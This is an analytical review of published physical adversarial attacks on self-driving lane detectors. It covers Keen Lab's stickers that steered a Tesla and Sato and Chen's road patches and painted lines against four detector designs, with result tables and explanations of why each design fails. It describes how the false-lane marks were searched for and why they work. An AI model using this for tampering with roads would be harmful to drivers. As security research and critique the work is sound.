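The best-known attack on a pixel-labelling detector in a production car comes from Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that stickers on the road had sent a Tesla into the oncoming lane. Jing, Tang and colleagues gave the full account in *Too Good to Be Safe*, presented at the 2021 USENIX Security conference, where they explained how they had found stickers that worked.

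They reverse-engineered the software of a Model S running a 2018 version of Autopilot until they could read both the camera image that entered the lane detector and its output, a grid of 640 by 416 values, each giving the detector's confidence at one pixel. From this work, Sato and Chen classify the Tesla's detector as segmentation-based, and they take Tesla's choice of this approach as a sign of careful design. The grid doesn't show whether the network uses anything like SCNN's message passing.

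Jing and colleagues treated the detector as a black box. They added small bright marks to camera images and searched for the ones with the best score, which they defined as

score = total confidence of the false lane's pixels / total brightness added to the image.

A high score means that a mark drivers would hardly notice produces a strong false lane. Jing and colleagues tried this on five images in which the detector had found no lane on the side they were attacking, and produced a false lane in all five. In three of the images, the mark was only 1 cm wide. White stickers on a real road also produced false lanes, in both bright and dark conditions. The researchers blame the detector's over-sensitivity to faint markings, which led it to accept a thin sticker as a lane.

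They then tested whether the car would follow such a lane. They placed stickers at a crossroads, where the painted lines stop, and drove through with Autopilot steering at just over 40 km/h. The car swerved along the false lane, ended up 5.1 m to the side and kept driving in the oncoming lane.

Jing and colleagues say the car needs only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways, less than the 1.2 to 1.35 seconds a driver takes to react to something unexpected. But that is too short for the whole swerve, because a car starting from straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The figure does match a car already travelling at 30° to the road. The driver would therefore have had more time than the paper implies, though perhaps still not much.

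The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* quoted Tesla's 2019 response that the researchers had altered the physical environment around the car. According to Jing and colleagues, Tesla later confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

The test proves that a car on the market could act on a lane that wasn't there, but it is much weaker evidence about driving in a marked lane. The crossroads had no real lane markings, whereas on a highway the false lane would have to displace or outweigh two painted lines. Sato and Chen point out that makers generally don't design lane centering for intersections without lane lines. For this reason, Sato and colleagues ran their road patch tests in conditions it is designed for.

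In their 2019 report, quoted by Sophos, the Tencent researchers called Autopilot's lane recognition robust in an ordinary environment, without strong light, rain, snow or dust. They attributed the failure at the crossroads partly to the rest of the system, because Autopilot based its driving decision only on the lanes it detected and could not recognise that one of them belonged to oncoming traffic.

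## UltraFast: choosing one cell in each row

A lane line runs roughly along the road, so it normally crosses each row of a camera image only once. SCNN doesn't use this fact when it classifies pixels, and a later step picks one point per row. In row-wise classification, the network picks that point itself. For each lane line and each of a fixed set of rows, it selects a position or reports that the line is absent. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists row-wise classification as one of four main families of lane detector and notes that it needs little computation.

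Qin, Wang and Li designed UltraFast, introduced in *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (2020), to be fast enough for cars with several cameras and to locate lines hidden by traffic or bad light. Sato and Chen also place CondLaneNet, a 2021 detector, in the row-wise family, but UltraFast is the only member they attacked.

### From cells to a position

For TuSimple images, UltraFast uses 56 rows spaced 10 pixels apart, at the heights the dataset defines. It divides each row into 100 cells, so each cell covers 12.8 of the image's 1280 pixels of width. Wider cells would make the correct cell easier to choose but the lane position less precise.

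For every lane line, the network gives each cell in a row a score, plus one more score for "no line in this row". A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of cell k = exp(score of k) / (sum of exp(score) over all the options).

Because the total is fixed, one cell can gain probability only if others lose it.

The software can then report the cell with the highest probability, or it can leave out the "no line" option and average the positions of all the cells, weighted by probability:

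position = Σ k × (probability of cell k), for k from 1 to 100.

Qin and colleagues found the average slightly more accurate on TuSimple, at 95.87% against 95.77%. Sato and Chen cite the 95.87% figure for the model they attacked and took its weights from the official code, so the model probably uses the average.

In the toy disturbance, suppose that in each of the three nearest rows the true cell keeps 60% of the probability and a false cell 60 pixels to the right gets 40%. The true cell still has the highest probability, so a detector that reports the peak makes no error. The averaged position moves by 40% of the distance, or 24 pixels, to a spot where there may be no sign of a line. That exceeds the 20-pixel tolerance, so accuracy drops to 70% and the line counts as missed for F1. If the false cell got only 30%, the shift would be 18 pixels and accuracy would stay at 100%.

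If the false cell gets 60% of the probability, a line placed at the peak jumps the full 60 pixels, while a line placed at the average moves 36. Averaging therefore makes the detector more sensitive to weak interference and less sensitive to strong interference. An attacker can't make the line jump suddenly by slightly changing the probabilities of two nearly tied cells, but any probability that shifts to one side moves the line a little.

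This probably made Sato and Chen's attacks better suited to UltraFast than to SCNN. Their objective, the expected road center, weights positions by probability almost exactly as UltraFast does, whereas SCNN's lines depend only on the peaks. The same 200 rounds of adjustment may therefore have been more effective against UltraFast.

### What the structural loss adds

Nothing described so far connects one row to the next. Qin and colleagues encourage smooth lines through the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. They add a two-part structural loss to the usual penalty for choosing the wrong cell.

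The first part compares the probabilities in neighbouring rows and penalises differences between them, because a continuous line should be in nearly the same place in both. The second part penalises bends. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the averaged positions in three successive rows, the penalty is

|(x₁ − x₂) − (x₂ − x₃)|,

which is zero when the three points lie on a straight line. A 60-pixel jog between rows 3 and 4 of the toy example would add 120 pixels to this penalty, 60 as the line leaves its old course and 60 as it settles into the new one.

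With a ResNet34 backbone (the first stage of image processing), the structural loss raised TuSimple accuracy from 95.64% to 95.96%. The loss is of doubtful value against a patch because it acts only during training. It can make the network more likely to predict smooth lines on ordinary roads, but the finished detector has no step that checks or corrects a line's shape.

The penalty for bends also can't distinguish a correct straight line from one that leads out of the lane. Suppose a patch draws 40% of the probability to a cell 60 pixels to the right in every row. The line then moves 24 pixels and stays straight, so the penalty is still zero. But because of perspective, 24 pixels can be about 12 cm of road near the car and 1.2 m further ahead. Seen from above, the line veers steadily to the right, and the steering follows it.

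### Why it is fast

UltraFast computes far fewer outputs than a detector that labels pixels. On the CULane dataset, it uses 28 rows of 150 cells for up to four lines. Counting the "no line" option for each row, that is about 17,000 values per image. Labelling every pixel of an 800 by 288 image as background or one of four lines takes 1.15 million values.

Qin and colleagues reported that the ResNet18 version, which Sato and Chen later attacked, ran at 322.5 frames a second, against 7.5 for SCNN. Some of that difference comes from the small backbone and from leaving out SCNN's message passing. But when they compared methods on the same ResNet34 backbone, row-wise classification still took only 5.9 milliseconds per image, against 50.5 for plain pixel labelling.

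When a camera delivers a new frame every 50 milliseconds, UltraFast finishes each frame well before the next arrives, while SCNN takes 133.5 milliseconds per image on the same kind of hardware and is too slow to process every frame.

### Results under attack

The first two columns show results from the image test, and the last two show results from the highway test.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
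|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 77% | – | – |
| White-box patch | 36% | 8% | 75% | 90% |
| Black-box patch | 83% | 72% | 50% | 48% |
| Drawn line | 58% | 35% | 83% | 93% |

Under the white-box patch, UltraFast's accuracy and F1 fell further than any other detector's and ended lowest. Its F1 dropped to 8%, meaning roughly one line in twelve was still close enough to the annotation to count as correct.

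UltraFast's highway results were much less unusual. The white-box patch succeeded in the intended direction in 30 of 40 cases, compared with 31 for both SCNN and LaneATT. The two tests can disagree partly because accuracy treats a missing point and a misplaced point alike. If a patch makes "no line" the most likely option in a row, the score drops as much as if the line had moved a metre, but the effect on steering may be quite different.

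The collapse in image scores also didn't recur on other images. In the one-second test, the white-box patch cut UltraFast's accuracy from 92% to 60% and its F1 from 81% to 21%, but both scores under attack were the second best of the four detectors. Its average E2E-LD rose from 0.18 m to 0.58 m, between SCNN and LaneATT.

The drawn line did at least as well as the white-box patch on the highway, with 33 targeted successes to the patch's 30. The difference is too small to mean much, but the line needed no access to the network's weights. Sato and Chen consider this kind of weakness severe because a line is much easier to put on a road than a computed patch.

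The untargeted figure for the black-box patch can't be right. Untargeted success includes every targeted success, so the rate can't be lower than 50%, and Sato and Chen report 93% for the same attack in their transfer results.

UltraFast's benign failure rate was 25%, or about five of the 20 recordings. Qin and colleagues warn that a classifier like theirs easily overfits, so they rotated and shifted the training images to counter this. UltraFast may therefore have failed on some recordings because the lines in the trimmed highway images were in slightly unfamiliar positions. This can't be the whole explanation, since SCNN has no such classifier and failed more often.

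Patches computed on UltraFast transferred less well than the others, throwing the other three detectors off course in 66% of cases on average, compared with 85% to 90% for patches computed on SCNN, LaneATT or PolyLaneNet. White-box patches made for the other detectors worked against UltraFast in 85% to 93% of cases, about as often as patches made for UltraFast itself. The patches made for UltraFast may exploit peculiarities that the other networks don't share, but UltraFast clearly has more general weaknesses as well.

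### Does UltraFast rely too much on local features?

Sato and Chen suggest that UltraFast relies too much on local features because its "divide-and-conquer strategy" splits lane detection into a separate choice for each row. If they are right, a single painted line could determine the choices in the rows it crosses, with little influence from the rest of the road.

The network's structure doesn't support the first step of this argument. UltraFast splits its output into rows but not its input, so every choice, for every line and row, draws on the same features from the whole image. Qin and colleagues gave each choice this full-image receptive field so that other lanes, the shape of the road or even the direction of traffic could help locate a hidden line. They see this as an advantage over pixel labelling, where each decision usually depends on a smaller area. SCNN's message passing extends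 that area, so neither network is confined to local evidence.

However, training determines which parts of its receptive field the network actually uses. Most TuSimple images show clear markings, so a network could do well on them by finding the nearest bright stripe in each row and largely ignoring everything else. Sato and Chen's suggestion could therefore be true of this trained network even though the row-wise design doesn't require it.

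A detector that relies on local evidence should do especially badly where the markings are missing, so results on such roads offer a weak test of whether UltraFast relies on it. On CULane scenes without visible lines, Qin and colleagues' ResNet18 version had an F1 of 40.2, compared with 43.4 for SCNN. But it trailed SCNN by almost as much on normal roads, 87.7 to 90.6, so the missing lines didn't lower its score noticeably more than SCNN's.

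UltraFast trailed SCNN by slightly more in shadow, at 62.8 to 66.9. Shadows are hard for lane detectors generally, and *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of misleading road conditions, found them the most damaging of the 14 kinds it tested. With the larger ResNet34 backbone, UltraFast beat SCNN both in shadow (69.3) and without lines (44.4). Row-wise classification evidently doesn't prevent a network from using context, though these networks were trained on CULane and the attacked one on TuSimple.

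The lower of the two conflicting black-box figures, 48%, counts against the suggestion because SCNN did worse. If the 93% figure is correct, that objection no longer applies.

UltraFast's wide view may also have made the drawn line more effective. Because the network uses the whole image to choose a cell in each row, a false line near the car can change the reported position much further up the road, where the real markings are untouched. A network that relied only on local features would make errors only in the rows that the false line crosses.

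Researchers could test these two explanations with a simulated disturbance that covers only a few rows. If UltraFast mainly uses local features, the detected line should move only in those rows. If it uses the whole scene, the line should either move in undisturbed rows too or stay in place everywhere because the rest of the road is clean. With access to the weights, researchers could also calculate directly how strongly each reported position responds to each part of the image.

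Neither measurement would show whether the row-wise design causes the vulnerability. The best test would be to run the same drawn-line attack on two networks that Qin and colleagues had already trained with the same ResNet34 backbone, one using pixel labelling and the other row-wise classification. This would remove the difference in backbone that complicates the comparison with SCNN. If the row-wise network failed clearly more often, its design would be a likely cause. Switching that network from the average to the peak, which requires no retraining, would then show how much of the difference comes from how it reads a position.

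### Ultra Fast Lane Detection v2

Qin, Zhang and Li (2022) presented a successor, v2, in *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification*. The lines of neighbouring lanes often run almost horizontally through the camera image, so a small error in a line's height becomes a large error in its position along a row. For these lines, v2 instead chooses a cell in each of a set of columns. It still uses rows for the two lines of the ego lane, which are the lines used for lane centering.

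For those two lines, v2 works much as UltraFast does, reading the whole image's features and averaging the cell positions. The main change is in training, where v2 replaces the structural loss with a penalty on the distance between the averaged position and the true one. Even a little probability in a distant cell shifts the average noticeably, so this penalty should teach the network to keep the probability in such cells close to zero on ordinary roads, though it may not stay that low under a patch.

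On CULane, v2 raised the ResNet18 version's F1 from 68.4 to 74.7 at about the same speed, and from 62.8 to 74.7 in shadow. Qin and colleagues did not test v2 against attacks, and there appears to be no published test of it against a road patch or drawn line. The better score in shadow is encouraging, but it may not carry over to patches, which, unlike shadows, are computed to exploit the network's weaknesses.

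## LaneATT: correcting straight candidate lines

LaneATT starts with whole lines, whereas SCNN and UltraFast assemble a lane line from separate points. It places the same set of straight candidate lines, called anchors, over every image, scores each one, and bends the highest-scoring ones to fit the road.

The idea comes from object detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which start from many preset boxes and adjust the ones that seem to contain a car or a pedestrian. In 2019 Line-CNN replaced the boxes with lines, but its developers did not release their code. In *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues presented LaneATT as a faster detector of the same kind, with public code. On TuSimple, the ResNet34 version that Sato and Chen attacked has 95.63% accuracy and an F1 of 96.77%, and processes 171 frames a second.

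### Choosing the candidates

An anchor consists of a starting point on the left, right or bottom edge of the image and an angle. The full set, which LaneATT shares with Line-CNN, has 2,782 anchors. Many are useless, for example because they start above the horizon, so Tabelini and colleagues kept the 1,000 that most often lay close to a real lane line in the training images. F1 on CULane was 76.7 with 1,000 anchors, 68.7 with 250 and 75.9 with 1,250.

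This selection makes the detector depend on its training data, because a LaneATT trained on TuSimple can only start from lines that are common in TuSimple images.

### Reading the image along each line

The backbone turns a 640 by 360 image into a coarse grid of features. A ResNet34 normally shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction, which leaves about 11 rows of 20 cells. For each anchor, LaneATT takes the features of one cell per row, the one the line passes through:

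column = (row − starting row) / tan θ + starting column,

where θ is the anchor's angle and the result is rounded to a whole cell. Together, these cells describe what the image contains along that line.

Line-CNN used only the features at the point where each candidate line meets the edge of the image. When Tabelini and colleagues made LaneATT do the same, its F1 on CULane fell from 76.7 to 64.9, a far larger drop than removing any other part caused.

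Traffic may hide much of a lane line, so LaneATT also lets each candidate draw on the others, through a step known as attention. A small layer uses the features of candidate i to give every other candidate j a weight w, and these weights add up to 1. Then

global features of i = Σ w(i, j) × (local features of j), summed over all j except i.

Attention lets a candidate on a hidden right-hand line use evidence from a visible left-hand one. But removing attention lowered F1 by only 0.9 points, so most of LaneATT's accuracy on ordinary roads seems to come from evidence near the line itself, or from context that the backbone has already mixed into each cell.

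### Scores, offsets and duplicates

From the local and global features, LaneATT computes the probability that a candidate corresponds to a real lane line, the length of that line and 72 sideways offsets, one for each of 72 evenly spaced heights. The position it reports at each height is

position = anchor position + offset.

Neighbouring offsets don't have to be similar, so the reported line can take almost any shape, but the training favours small corrections. It counts an anchor as a match if its average horizontal distance from a real line is under 15 pixels, and as background if it is over 20. The network learns offsets only from matches. Fifteen pixels of LaneATT's input correspond to 30 pixels of a full-size TuSimple image, so the network learns to correct a line by less than 30 pixels on average. It depends on the scores to find a candidate that is already close to the real line.

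Several neighbouring anchors usually match the same lane line. To remove these duplicates, LaneATT keeps the highest-scoring line, deletes any others that lie close to it on average, and repeats this with the remaining lines.

### Keeping the right candidate or switching

In the toy disturbance, LaneATT's output depends mainly on which candidate gets the highest score. Suppose the anchor along the true line still scores highest. The evidence is off by 18 pixels on average, which is within the range of corrections the network has learned. The offsets could reproduce the jog, which would lower accuracy to 70%. But real lane lines rarely have such jogs, so the network might make only a small correction. If the correction stays within 20 pixels at every row, accuracy remains 100%.

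The disturbance could also make LaneATT select a different candidate. The straight line that best fits all ten points is 52 pixels to the right of the true line in row 1, crosses it at about row 8 and ends 16 pixels to its left in row 10. If LaneATT reported this line uncorrected, only five of the ten points would be within 20 pixels of the true line, although the disturbance affected only three rows.

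Perspective makes the tilt worse because 52 pixels close to the car cover about 26 cm of road, while 16 pixels at the far end could cover 80 cm. Seen from above, the line leads left, so a disturbance to the right could steer the car left.

A small change in the scores can be enough to make LaneATT choose a tilted line over the correct one. Suppose the correct candidate has a score of 0.50 and the tilted one 0.45, and a patch changes these to 0.46 and 0.48. The two lines are only 23 pixels apart on average, so the software would probably keep the tilted line and delete the correct one as a duplicate. The tilted candidate's offsets should pull it back towards the true line, but LaneATT computes them from the same features that the patch disturbed.

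### Results under attack

The first two columns show results from the image test, and the last two show results from the highway test.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94% | 88% | – | – |
| White-box patch | 51% | 29% | 78% | 98% |
| Black-box patch | 87% | 77% | 53% | 88% |
| Drawn line | 78% | 63% | 90% | 95% |

Without an attack, LaneATT had the best accuracy and F1 of the four detectors. It also had the best scores under the black-box patch and the drawn line. Its accuracy fell below SCNN's only under the white-box patch.

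LaneATT did worst on the highway. In every column, attacks succeeded against it at least as often as against any other detector, unless the disputed 93% figure for UltraFast under the black-box patch is correct. LaneATT's benign failure rate was 20%, or about four of the 20 recordings, which is lower than SCNN's and UltraFast's. Poor driving without an attack therefore can't explain why it did worse than they did under attack.

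The results of the one-second test are consistent with those of the highway test. The white-box patch raised LaneATT's average E2E-LD from 0.21 m to 0.72 m, the largest deviation under attack among the four detectors.

LaneATT's results on ordinary roads gave no sign of this weakness. On CULane, Tabelini and colleagues measured an F1 of 78.2 in shadow and 88.4 on roads with painted arrows, compared with 66.9 and 84.1 for SCNN. Those figures are for a LaneATT model trained on CULane, not the one attacked, but they suggest that a detector's performance under everyday distractions is a poor guide to how well it will handle adversarial patches.

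The black-box patch pushed the car past the threshold in 35 of 40 cases, but in 14 of those it did so only in the direction the attacker didn't want. This could happen because LaneATT switches to a tilted candidate, or because the attack objective rewards changes in LaneATT's scores even when no line moves.

### Straight anchors or unfamiliar images?

The drawn line sent the car in the intended direction in 36 of 40 cases. The white-box patch did so in 31, even though the attacker had the network's weights. Sato and Chen point out that a gradient-based attack can get stuck on a pattern that no small change improves, while a search that tries many different lines may avoid this. That could explain why the patch did less well than it might have, but not why a single painted line was so effective.

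Sato and Chen offer two possible reasons. One is that LaneATT's candidate lines, or anchors, are straight, which may make it sensitive to straight marks on the road. This is plausible because a painted line along an anchor shows up in every cell that LaneATT uses for that part of the anchor.

If this is the cause, a curved mark of the same length and brightness should mislead LaneATT less than a straight one. The weakness should also appear on any set of road images and in other anchor-based detectors, but not in detectors without anchors.

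The existing results don't support this very well. The drawn line succeeded in 33 cases against UltraFast, which has no anchors, and in 36 against LaneATT, a difference too small to separate them. Real lane markings are also mostly straight, so any lane detector can be expected to respond to straight marks.

The weakness did not show up clearly on TuSimple images either, where the drawn line lowered LaneATT's accuracy by 16 points, about the same as SCNN's 17 and much less than UltraFast's 29. This comparison is imperfect because the image test scored detections without letting the car drift and confined the line to an area 3.6 m wide instead of 5.4 m.

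The attack objective for LaneATT is a sum that isn't divided by the total probability, so an extra false line raises it even when the line appears on the left. An attacker steering left wants the sum to fall, so the search should reject a mark that only adds a confident false line. Yet with 36 successes in 40 cases, at least 16 of the 20 attacks to the left worked. If the code follows the formula, many of those painted lines probably shifted or weakened the detection of a real line, which is a more complicated effect than a straight anchor matching a straight mark.

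The other possible reason is that LaneATT is overfitted to TuSimple's brighter, clearer images. On a dull image, the real lines might get low scores, leaving a clean white line as the strongest candidate. This would explain why the drawn line did little damage on TuSimple images and much more on comma2k19. If this is the reason, brightening the recordings or training LaneATT on similar ones should weaken the attack.

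Results on unattacked images give this explanation some support. On the comma2k19 images from the one-second test, Sato and Chen measured 89% accuracy and 75% F1 for LaneATT, down from 94% and 88% on TuSimple. SCNN and UltraFast scored higher on the new images than on TuSimple, and LaneATT dropped from first place to third.

LaneATT could also be overfitted to where lines appear in the image, because it discards anchors that rarely match a TuSimple line. Trimming the comma2k19 images to similar proportions should have reduced this problem, but if a lane line still fell in an unusual position, LaneATT might have already discarded the best anchor for it.

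The results with black-box patches are also more consistent with overfitting than with straight anchors as the cause of LaneATT's vulnerability. Patches that Sato and Chen made for the other three detectors misled LaneATT in 93% to 95% of cases, slightly more often than patches made for LaneATT. These patches contained no added white line, so almost anything seems to have been enough to disturb LaneATT on these roads.

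Overfitting does not yet explain why the attacks affected LaneATT more than three other detectors trained on the same dataset. Sato and Chen gave all four some further training on comma2k19 images, and LaneATT still strayed furthest under the white-box patch, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. They did not repeat the drawn-line attack after this training, so overfitting may or may not explain LaneATT's results under that attack.

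On balance, overfitting explains more of the results, though both explanations could be partly right. To help separate them without any retraining, researchers could repeat the drawn-line attack on the same recordings after matching their brightness and contrast to TuSimple's, and, in a second experiment, replace the straight lines with gently curved ones.

### Later anchor-based detectors

LaneATT was the only anchor-based detector with public code when Sato and Chen made their comparison, so they could not tell whether its weakness to a drawn line came from LaneATT's particular design or from the use of anchors in general. They called for more research.

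Later anchor-based detectors include ADNet and CLRNet, which refines its candidate lines in several stages. LaneATT appears to be the only anchor-based detector with a published test against a printed road patch.

Several studies come close to testing road patches against anchor-based detectors. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for autonomous driving, attacked CLRNet with small changes throughout the digital image, and used physical patches only against object detectors. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) covers both LaneATT and ADNet, but its attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished detector makes a chosen mistake when a trigger appears, such as a spot of mud or a small traffic cone. This provides little evidence about detectors trained on clean data. LanEvil also includes anchor-based detectors, but its misleading road conditions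 are not patches computed against them.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) comes closest to testing a drawn line. It studies bright stripes that sunlight casts on a shaded road. The researchers added simulated stripes to road images and searched for ones that three detectors would report as lane lines. One of these detectors, CLRerNet, a modified version of CLRNet, accepted false lines at a wide range of distances from the real marking.

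TwinLiteNet, which labels pixels, was vulnerable over a similarly wide range. The third detector, HybridNets, was mostly misled by stripes close to the centre line or the kerb. Bright, straight marks can evidently mislead both a newer anchor-based detector and one without anchors, which is another reason to doubt that straight anchors are the main cause.

The search used one combined score for all three detectors, so it did not look for the worst stripe for each. It measured only whether a detector reported the stripe as a lane line. The researchers used openpilot in the driving tests, so they did not measure how far CLRerNet's mistakes would have moved a car.

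## PolyLaneNet: predicting the coefficients of a curve

PolyLaneNet outputs an equation for each lane line, from which the line's positions can be calculated, whereas SCNN, UltraFast and LaneATT output a series of positions. Many lane detectors at the time first found the pixels of a line and then fitted a curve to them. In *PolyLaneNet*, Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) sought to avoid these two steps with a network that predicts the curve directly from the image. It processes 115 frames a second.

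Sato and Chen call this approach curve fitting. The name is slightly misleading, because PolyLaneNet predicts the coefficients directly, rather than detecting points along each line and fitting a curve to them.

### From an image to a polynomial

PolyLaneNet shrinks the camera image to 640 by 360 pixels and passes it through a small backbone, EfficientNet-b0. A single layer then turns the resulting features into a short list of numbers. For each lane line that the network can report, the list contains:

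- four coefficients, a to d
- the height in the image at which the line begins
- a confidence between 0 and 1.

One more number gives the height of the horizon, where all the lines end. The horizontal position of a line at height y is

x = a y³ + b y² + c y + d.

The software discards any line with a confidence below 0.5 and uses the rest as they are. Unlike LaneATT, it doesn't have to remove duplicates, because training assigns each output to one line, in order from left to right across the bottom of the image.

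The training loss penalises the squared distance between the curve and the annotated points, but ignores points already within 20 pixels of the curve. Tabelini and colleagues did this to focus training on points that were still badly aligned. As a side effect, the loss does not reward fitting a point more closely than 20 pixels.

### One coefficient moves the whole line

Suppose y runs from 0 at the bottom of the image to 1 at the top, and x from 0 to 1 across a width of 1280 pixels. Raising d by 0.05 moves the entire line 64 pixels sideways. Raising c by the same amount tilts the line, moving it 6 pixels a tenth of the way up the image and 32 pixels halfway up. Raising a by 0.05 bends the line, moving it less than a pixel a tenth of the way up and 8 pixels halfway up.

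Each coefficient affects the whole line, so a patch that changes one also moves the line where the road is clean. An attacker can therefore move the line without covering its whole length, but can't put a kink in it.

Developers of other lane detectors regard this as a weakness. *Dense Hybrid Proposal Modulation for Lane Detection* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) warns that curve-based detectors are sensitive to the parameters they predict, because an error in a high-order coefficient directly changes the shape of the lane. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) likewise describes these coefficients as a source of instability that can distort a lane unpredictably. Both papers discuss ordinary accuracy, but an attacker could exploit the same sensitivity.

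### The toy disturbance as a smooth line

A least-squares fit can stand in for PolyLaneNet in the toy disturbance. Sato and colleagues give the formula in their description of openpilot, where a fitting step turns lane line points into a polynomial:

coefficients = (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ P,

where P holds the positions of the points and each row of V holds the powers of one point's distance along the line. PolyLaneNet doesn't carry out this calculation. But its training also favours coefficients with a small squared error, so the fit shows roughly what a network would report if it gave all ten rows equal weight.

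The table shows the displacement in pixels at each row, with positive numbers to the right. A straight line probably approximates PolyLaneNet's output better, because the model tends to predict nearly straight lines, but it can also produce the cubic.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual evidence | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
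| Straight line | 52 | 45 | 37 | 29 | 22 | 14 | 7 | −1 | −9 | −16 |
| Cubic | 69 | 52 | 36 | 21 | 10 | 1 | −5 | −6 | −3 | 5 |

The straight line, the same one that could mislead LaneATT, is off by more than 20 pixels in five rows, which gives it an accuracy of 50%. The cubic is off by that much in four rows, for an accuracy of 60%. Pixel labels that follow the evidence exactly are wrong in only three rows, for an accuracy of 70%. In the nearest row, the cubic overshoots the disturbance by 9 pixels.

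A smooth line can't jump sideways between two rows of the image, but it can still be far enough off to lead out of the lane.

### Results under attack

The first two columns show results from the image test, and the last two show results from the highway test.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72% | 50% | – | – |
| White-box patch | 53% | 19% | 48% | 78% |
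| Black-box patch | 65% | 42% | 25% | 43% |
| Drawn line | 68% | 43% | 30% | 48% |

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet had by far the lowest accuracy and F1 of the four detectors. But on the highway, every attack succeeded less often against it than against any other detector. The white-box patch sent the car in the intended direction in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 30 or 31 for the others. The drawn line did so in 12 cases, about half as many as for SCNN, the next lowest.

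PolyLaneNet also had the lowest failure rate without an attack, at 5%, or about one of the 20 recordings. The other three detectors each failed on four to six.

In the one-second test, PolyLaneNet was least affected by the attack. The white-box patch raised its average E2E-LD by 0.18 m, from 0.20 m to 0.38 m, according to Sato and Chen. The increases were 0.27 m for SCNN, 0.40 m for UltraFast and 0.51 m for LaneATT.

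PolyLaneNet was the least vulnerable of the four detectors in these results, but the white-box patch still pushed the car past the threshold in 31 of 40 highway cases. The figure for UltraFast was 36, and the difference could be chance. PolyLaneNet's advantage is clearer when only the intended direction counts, because in 12 of its 31 cases the car went only in the opposite direction.

There are at least four possible reasons for PolyLaneNet's lead, and they have very different implications for anyone choosing a design.

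### Do smooth curves protect the steering?

In their 2021 preprint, Sato and Chen report that PolyLaneNet resisted the attacks best, and they point to a bias toward straight lines as an explanation. Wu and colleagues cite only this preprint when they state that researchers have proved curve-based detectors "more robust due to the smoothness of the fitting curve". Sato and Chen don't credit smoothness, and they even suggest that SCNN benefited from lines that were not smoothly curved.

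Some evidence suggests that the shape of PolyLaneNet's errors helped. Sato and Chen found that its lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones in attacked images where its accuracy was only 76% when the attack pushed left and 51% when it pushed right. SCNN's lines curved heavily but had higher accuracy, at 79% for left and 63% for right.

The one-second test supports the same conclusion. When Sato and Chen widened the accuracy tolerance from 20 to 50 pixels, PolyLaneNet scored 81% under attack, UltraFast 82% and SCNN 83%. These scores suggest that the three detectors made errors of about the same size in the image, yet PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the centre. Its errors were probably less harmful because of their shape or their position along the line.

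The position of PolyLaneNet's errors could matter as much as their shape. Tabelini and colleagues found that, on unattacked TuSimple images, PolyLaneNet was very accurate close to the camera and less accurate towards the horizon. Errors far ahead lower its accuracy but affect the steering less than errors close to the camera.

It is also doubtful that the car steered by smooth curves only when it used PolyLaneNet. Openpilot fits a polynomial to lane line points before it computes a path, and the comparison used openpilot's controller. If Sato and Chen kept the fitting step, it smoothed the other detectors' lines too.

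Further training on comma2k19 images removed PolyLaneNet's lead, although it still produced the same kind of curve. A smooth output format therefore can't be enough by itself to produce that lead.

### A bias toward straight lines

Tabelini and colleagues reported that PolyLaneNet does poorly on sharply curved markings. They suspect that it learned to predict nearly straight lines because most lines in the TuSimple images are nearly straight.

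Curvature matters little on this dataset. The PolyLaneNet paper reports validation accuracy of 88.63% for a version of the network trained to output only straight lines, 88.89% for one limited to second-degree curves and 88.62% for the standard cubic version. It also reports the best score that each degree allows, found by fitting polynomials directly to the test annotations. Perfectly placed straight lines would reach 96.22%, which is higher than LaneATT's published accuracy.

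Sato and Chen acknowledge that this bias probably helped PolyLaneNet in their highway test, because highways are mostly straight. If the network predicts two straight lines by default and the real lane is straight, the patch has to overcome a strong tendency towards the correct result.

An extreme case shows how this could distort the test. A detector that ignored the camera and always reported two straight lines on either side of the car would have an attack success rate of 0%, because the car would take the same path with and without the attack.

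Such a detector would show up in the benign failure rate, but only on bends. At 65 mph a car travels about 73 m in 2.5 seconds. If it drives straight ahead while the road curves with a radius of 3.6 km, it ends up about 0.735 m from the human driver's path, the threshold for a failure. PolyLaneNet failed on about one recording in 20, so either it followed gentle bends correctly or nearly all the recordings were straighter than that.

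Repeating the attacks on curved roads would help separate these possibilities. If PolyLaneNet's lead comes from a bias toward straight lines, the model should fail more often on bends even without a patch, and its lead under attack should shrink. If the lead comes from predicting smooth curves, it should remain, because a cubic can describe an ordinary bend well. Cubics fitted to the TuSimple annotations reached 97.84% accuracy.

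The curved-road test would have to measure the car's distance from the lane centre, as E2E-LD does. Otherwise a detector that sent the car straight on at a bend, with or without a patch, would look robust. The test would also need recordings with speed and steering data. Wu and colleagues used the CurveLanes dataset, in which more than 90% of the samples contain curves, but only to score detections in images.

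An easier experiment would be to attack the linear, quadratic and cubic versions of PolyLaneNet on the existing recordings. All three are almost equally accurate, so any large difference in how far the car strayed would probably come from the lane shapes each version can output.

### Lower accuracy and lower sensitivity

In their workshop paper, Sato and Chen describe PolyLaneNet's result as a typical trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A network that responds less to fine detail may place lines less precisely, but a patch made of fine detail will also affect it less. PolyLaneNet's training ignored errors under 20 pixels, which could have made the network less responsive to fine detail.

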